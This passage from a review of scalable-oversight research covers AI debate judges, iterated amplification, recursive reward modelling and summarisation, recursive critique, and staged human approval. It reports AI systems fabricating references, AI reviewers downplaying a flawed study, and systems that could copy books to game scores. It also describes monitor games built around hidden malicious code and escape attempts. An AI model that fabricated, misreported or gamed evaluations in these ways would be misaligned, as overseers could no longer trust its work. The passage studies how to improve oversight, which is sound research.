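After a debate, judges were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. Of the 54 who started with the wrong specific answer, 19 (35%) corrected it, while only four (11%) of the 38 who started with the right one abandoned it. After consultancy, judges abandoned right answers about as often as they corrected wrong ones (44% against 41%), as one would expect when the adviser argues for a randomly chosen side.

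People with a false general belief improved more because more of them had started with a wrong answer. After the debate, 13 of the 36 who had started wrong corrected their answer (36%), compared with six of the 18 who had started wrong despite a true general belief (33%). In these small groups, a false belief did not seem to make wrong answers harder to correct. None of the changes within either group was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.

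### How big was the improvement?

The 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit. The debate judges happened to start ten points below the consultancy judges, so they had more room to improve. Their final accuracy was 8.8 points higher than the consultancy judges', but with groups this small, a gap of that size would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

Two other groups also read debates and gave a second answer before discussing the question with anyone. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither rise was significant on its own. Across all three groups, which total 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. About ten points is therefore a better estimate of the improvement, and about 41% of the second answers were still wrong.

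Keeping only confident verdicts removes some of these errors. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgements with a confidence of at least 85, just 27.6% of the judgements remained, and a quarter of those were still wrong.

It is also unclear whether a debate improves people's understanding of the wider topic. In a test of this, some judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, after the debate about American policy, they might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Their final accuracy of 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing.

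Carro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the benefit carries over, because this figure is almost the same as the 57.6% for judges who answered the question they had seen debated. But the margin of error on that comparison runs from about 13 points worse to 15 points better, so there could be a large loss or none.

The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them. An internet search would also refute some of the false positions, such as the claim that nobody has confirmed a planet outside the solar system. The experiment therefore shows that debate can correct simple factual mistakes, but not that it helps with questions people couldn't have looked up.

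### Adding more judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and calculated how each group would have voted, although the groups never met. After the debate, the majority was right in 62.5% of groups, up from 43.1% before it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised the figures to 65.3% after the debate and 45.8% before it. In weighted voting, one judge with a confidence of 90 can outvote two with a confidence of 40 each. The weighting changed the final result by only two groups out of 72, so it is weak evidence that weighted voting is better.

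Voting magnifies whatever tendency the judges already have. If each of three judges is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Across the three sets of people who read debates, those who started with a true general belief were right 70% of the time afterwards, and those who started with a false one were right 44% of the time. From these figures, the formula gives an expected accuracy of 78% and 41% for majority votes. Actual majority votes were right 83.3% of the time in groups where most people had started with the true belief, and 41.7% of the time where most had started with the false one. Adding judges who share a false belief can therefore make the verdict less accurate.

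Discussion made participants more confident but did not significantly improve their accuracy. After reading the debate, some participants talked in groups for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Others discussed the question with two AI models, one arguing for each answer. Their accuracy rose by three points, which was not significant, and their confidence rose by five. Someone who discusses a doubtful report with colleagues may therefore become more certain of it without good reason.

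### AI judges benefit less reliably

Using AI judges would save people a lot of time, but debate makes only some of them more accurate. When Carro and colleagues gave AI judges no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

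The larger models could often answer correctly without a debate, so a debate could add little and might lead them to a wrong answer. To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed models to hold a false view of the topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy by about ten points but moved Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further towards whichever view it had been given. The researchers had also told the models to change their view if the debate gave them good reason, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

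Rahman and colleagues had more success. They gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and beliefs of their human judges. After debates in which the debaters also knew these details, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. The two studies used different questions, and neither can show how a model would behave with a mistaken belief it had formed on its own.

### Judging a debate about one's own work

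None of these debate experiments tested judges who had helped write the disputed answer. The answers came from QuALITY, from an existing collection of claims, or from the researchers. Some participants in the experiment by Michael and colleagues both debated and judged, but they judged questions about stories they hadn't read.

A prior belief and an author's commitment both give the judge a favourite before the debate begins. But someone who wrongly thinks that supersonic aircraft don't exist loses nothing by changing their mind, whereas an author who changes their mind about a report may have to rewrite it and admit the mistake to their manager. The author may also have spent hours finding reasons to believe the report. However, an author knows where the evidence came from, so they may spot a debater's false claim about it that an outsider would miss.

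People who wrote an answer with an AI also can't be ideal judges of a debate about it. Recchia and colleagues describe the ideal judge as someone who starts out neutral and doesn't know which answer the AI prefers. People who wrote the answer have usually seen the AI argue for it, and if they then set up a debate, they will know which side is defending their own text.

The closest evidence is from the COVID-19 experiment, where only a third of the judges who were confident in a wrong answer changed it after a debate. If authors are at least as hard to persuade, most of those who are confident in a faulty passage would still approve it after a debate. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by planting errors in jointly written texts and having the author and a stranger judge the same debates about them.

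## Can a hard evaluation be split into parts a person can check?

A debate narrows a hard question to one small dispute that a judge can settle. *Recursive oversight* instead divides up the evaluation. People evaluate work on hard tasks with help from AI systems that were evaluated on easier tasks, so that nobody has to check anything too long or difficult for them. Two research proposals from 2018 describe how this might be done.

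In most of the experiments below, people judged work by an AI or a stranger. The exception is a study of AI-assisted research, where people decided whether to publish work they had helped shape.

### A person with many assistants

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification*. A person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of a model, and the model then learns to give the same answer by itself. Their main example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. The person might ask one copy to compare the designs' costs, another to compare how useful they would be, and a third to look for risks. The person then combines the answers, making value judgements such as how much a more reliable service is worth.

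At first the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only easy questions, and the model learns to copy those answers. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into parts the model can answer, and the model learns those answers too. The model keeps improving as long as the person working with several copies of it does at least a little better than one copy alone. Nobody needs to know the right answers in advance. The only standard for a good answer is how the person splits the questions and combines the results.

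Christiano and colleagues tried splitting questions into parts on five artificial tasks, with a simple program in place of the person. One task was like predicting where a card ends up when someone repeats the same shuffle many times. To find the card's position after 40 shuffles, the program split the question into where the card would be after 20 and where a card starting from there would be after another 20. The models learned the tasks almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while training on correct answers took tens of millions.

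The program always had a perfect way to split the question. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments can't show whether people could do the same with interesting real questions.

### Assistants that help with the evaluation

*Recursive reward modelling* applies a similar idea to judging work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) suggests first training an assistant on tasks that people can evaluate unaided, using a reward model as in RLHF. The assistant then helps people evaluate harder work, and their verdicts train the next system. For example, someone judging an AI's fantasy novel could use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* includes this among the methods the company wants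 to use.

With this method, the evaluation is itself a joint output. Someone may conclude that the plot makes sense after reading only an AI's summary of it, and if the summary leaves out a contradiction between two chapters, they will miss it. Leike and colleagues expect the person to do a smaller share of the evaluation with each new system, leaving more of the details to assistants they have come to trust. After enough rounds, a "human" verdict may be mostly the work of AI systems, and the person giving it may be no better able to judge it than a co-author is to judge a report they haven't fully read.

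The parts also have to cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the novel copies other books, the system may learn to copy them because this improves its scores for plot and prose. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI propose a list of things to check and another point out what the list omits. A person would still have to decide whether the list was complete.

### Summaries of summaries

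In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried splitting up a task with real text. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, averaging more than 100,000 words. The models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a program cut each book into short sections and a model summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, repeating the process until one summary covered the whole book.

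People wrote example summaries at each level and chose the better of two summaries the model had written. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which was a section of the book at the lowest level and a series of summaries higher up, so they could judge a summary of a novel without reading the novel. The researchers estimated that each example or judgement would have cost over 50 times as much if people had needed to read the whole book first.

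For the final test, the researchers had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full. The readers wrote their own summaries, then rated each other's and the models' from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, and some human summaries received the same ratings. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than people's. The models are long obsolete, but the way the errors arose still matters for anyone who splits up an evaluation.

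The summaries of whole books received lower ratings than the summaries at any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up from one level to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is inviting her to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A person checking that summary against the passage might reasonably accept it. The person checking the next level would see only the summary and have no reason to doubt it, so the error could reach the final summary even if everyone checked carefully.

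The summaries also lost information that didn't seem important in any one section. A small detail early in a mystery may later identify the murderer, and a character's growing resentment may show only in brief hints, each too minor for a chapter summary. The finished summaries often read like lists of events. In theory, more training at the higher levels could have made them more coherent, but models trained on every level and part of the book did no better than models trained only on the opening sections and the first summary that combined them.

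The levels do make some errors easier to trace, but only if the reader already suspects that something is wrong. A reader who doubts that the proposal happened can follow the claim down through the summaries to the original passage and read what surrounds it.

### Judging a critique of a critique

Evaluation might also become easier if people judge an existing critique instead of starting from the work itself. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether it becomes easier still to judge a critique of a critique. (This is a different team from the one that studied whether RLHF makes errors more convincing.)

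The study involved 32 graduates and 64 multiple-choice questions from each of five sources. Some participants answered a question and explained their reasoning. Others read two of these answers, criticised them and gave their own. At the next level, participants read two critiques as well as the original answers, then gave their own answer. Participants had up to 20 minutes per question at each level.

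A critique of critiques builds on two answers and two critiques, so the researchers counted it as five pieces of work. To check whether any improvement came just from the extra effort, they compared it with majority votes that took about as much work:

| Questions | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
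| School maths | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 84.9% |

Critiques of critiques were 4.5 points more accurate on average than a vote among answers, but only 1.6 points more accurate than a vote among the first-round critiques, or about one question in 64. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first round.

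Participants beat a majority vote of all the answers they had seen by 3 to 9 points, so they weren't simply following the majority. A further level of critique was tested only on English and school maths, where accuracy rose to 67.2% and 93.8% respectively. The best vote that took the same effort got only two or three fewer questions right, which is too small a difference to show that the extra level helped.

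Wen and colleagues then had participants judge answers and critiques by two AI models on harder maths and English questions. Unaided, participants got 44% of the maths questions and 34% of the English ones right, while the models' answers were right 46% to 66% of the time. In ten of twelve comparisons, people who read the AI's work were more accurate than the work they had just read. Across all twelve, they averaged about four points higher, so they did a little better than they would have by simply accepting the AI's work. But people who read the AI's critiques of critiques did worse than people who read its ordinary critiques in three out of four cases. These differences again amounted to only a few questions, but they don't support the idea that each extra level of critique makes AI work easier to judge.

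The choice of questions probably helped the participants. The researchers left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, so its answers to the remaining questions varied. People who read two of those answers would sometimes see a disagreement, which gave them a reason to look more closely. They would not see one if the model made the same mistake every time.

### How errors add up

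Leike and colleagues left open whether an assistant's mistakes would grow or shrink as people used it to train the next system. A simple calculation shows why this matters. If someone splits a report into 20 parts, and each check is right 98% of the time independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

To be 95% sure that all 20 were right, each check would have to be about 99.7% reliable.

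How much harm the errors do depends on whether the parts rely on each other. If the parts are separate and only one has a fault, the person checking that part still has a 98% chance of finding the fault, however many parts there are. If the report has no faults, there is a one in three chance of at least one false alarm, but a second check may correct it. The danger is greater when each step relies on the one before, as in the book summaries, because one mistake can reach the final result unnoticed.

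Repeating the checks can help a lot. If three people check each part, the majority decides, and their mistakes are independent, each verdict is right 99.9% of the time, and all 20 are right about 98% of the time. But if half of each person's mistakes come from something they all share, such as a misleading source or the same AI assistant, everyone has a 1% chance of being wrong together on each part. The chance that all 20 verdicts are right then drops to about 81%, and adding more people can't raise it above 82%. If they share all their mistakes, it falls back to 67%.

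AI critics may be wrong together quite often. Wen and colleagues also had AI models criticise pairs of their own answers:

| Answers the critic read | Gemma 2 9B right | Qwen2.5 14B right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3% | 98.4% |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3% | 55.5% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% | 1.1% |

When both answers were wrong, the critics hardly ever found the right answer. At the next two levels, they recovered from two wrong critiques less than 5% of the time. This suggests that repeatedly asking the same model to check its work will rarely correct the errors it makes consistently. It doesn't prove that an earlier error caused the later one, since a question a model gets wrong twice is probably hard for it anyway.

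A second check is more useful if it draws on different information. Another person reading the same short passage would probably make the same mistake about the marriage proposal, whereas someone who read the whole chapter would not. Organisations that split up an evaluation could therefore have someone check a small random sample of the finished work from beginning to end. Wu and colleagues learned from people who had read the whole books how much their summaries had lost.

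### Several small steps or one large one?

In recursive oversight, a trusted AI system could oversee a slightly stronger one, which could then oversee a stronger one still. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied when this works better than having the weakest system oversee the strongest directly. AI models played both the overseer and the system trying to defeat it, so the results don't show how well people would do as overseers.

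The models played four games. In the first three, a judge had to find the truth in a debate, a reviewer had to spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program, and a monitor had to stop an AI from escaping in a role-play. The fourth was Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify a secret killer.

Engels and colleagues measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating at a game is O and its opponent's is S, the overseer wins with probability

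1/(1 + 10^((S − O)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points lower therefore wins one time in eleven. But a model's rating at a particular game may differ from its general rating, because some games are easier for the overseer and others for its opponent. When the opponent's general rating was 400 points higher, the researchers estimated these success rates, using whatever number of steps worked best:

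| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden malicious code | 10.0% |
| Escape role-play | 9.4% |

The debate figure looks much better than the others partly because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success generally became less likely as the gap widened.

Dividing the gap into smaller steps makes each step more likely to succeed, but all of them have to succeed. The next table applies the researchers' model to a total gap of 800 points, assuming that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. In the middle two columns, the game favours the overseer, who plays 400 points better than an opponent of equal general ability. In the last column, the game favours neither side.

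| Number of steps | Each step succeeds (overseer favoured) | All steps succeed (overseer favoured) | All steps succeed (neither favoured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% | 0.03% |

When the game favours the overseer, four steps are much better than one, but eight are worse than four because there are more chances to fail. When it favours neither side, the overseer is always the weaker player and loses most steps, so adding steps makes failure more likely. Splitting up the oversight helps only if overseeing a system is easier than evading oversight, and even then the best chance of success in this example is one in three.

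That advantage can also disappear as models improve. In the game about malicious code, extra ability helped the attackers more than the reviewers. Two steps worked best for moderate gaps in ability, but one step worked best for large gaps. Engels and colleagues warn that real steps may depend on each other, so errors could build up or cancel out.

### Approving research at set stages

A simpler way to divide an evaluation is to have a person approve the work at fixed stages. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this in 280 runs of AI-assisted social science, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. In half of the main experiment's 200 runs, the AI carried out the whole study. In the other half, fixed code prepared the data and did the statistics, and a researcher had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and finally publication.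 The researcher made the first two decisions before seeing the results, so an attractive result couldn't influence either decision.

Three experts then assessed each study. They found critical failures in 72% of the studies without these controls and 16% of those with them. Fabrications such as invented references were the main problem in 21 of the 100 uncontrolled studies, compared with three of the controlled ones. The improvement was largest for studies of a population register from China's Qing dynasty, which the AI had probably seen little about in training. Of those studies, 88% had critical failures without the controls and 16% with them.

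This experiment is closer to judging one's own joint work than the others in this section, because the researcher who decided on publication had already approved the question and the method. The researcher could still reject the finished study. One study compared rural and urban residents to test whether a health insurance scheme reduced inflammation. The two groups were already following different trends before the scheme began, so the comparison couldn't isolate the scheme's effect. The AI reviewers initially played this down, but the researcher refused to approve publication.

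However, Zhu and colleagues counted such refusals as successes, so the 16% failure rate understates how many studies were flawed. The experts judged that 35 of the 100 controlled studies lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect, roughly half the 69 that lacked one without the controls. At least 19 of the 35 did not count as failures, presumably because the researcher had stopped them. Stopping bad studies is useful, but the failure rate can't show whether the researcher also rejected good ones, because refusing every study would have produced a rate of zero.

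The other 80 runs tested human approval and fixed code separately, with 20 runs for each combination:

| Who handled the data and statistics | Failures with human approval | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the AI | 45% | 70% |

Both controls seemed to help, but the evidence for fixed code is stronger. Human approval reduced the failures from 21 in 40 runs to 13, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 11% of the time. Fixed code reduced them from 23 to 11, and chance would produce a difference at least that large only about 1% of the time. The researchers didn't record how long people spent on each decision or what they looked at, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of approval came from careful checking.
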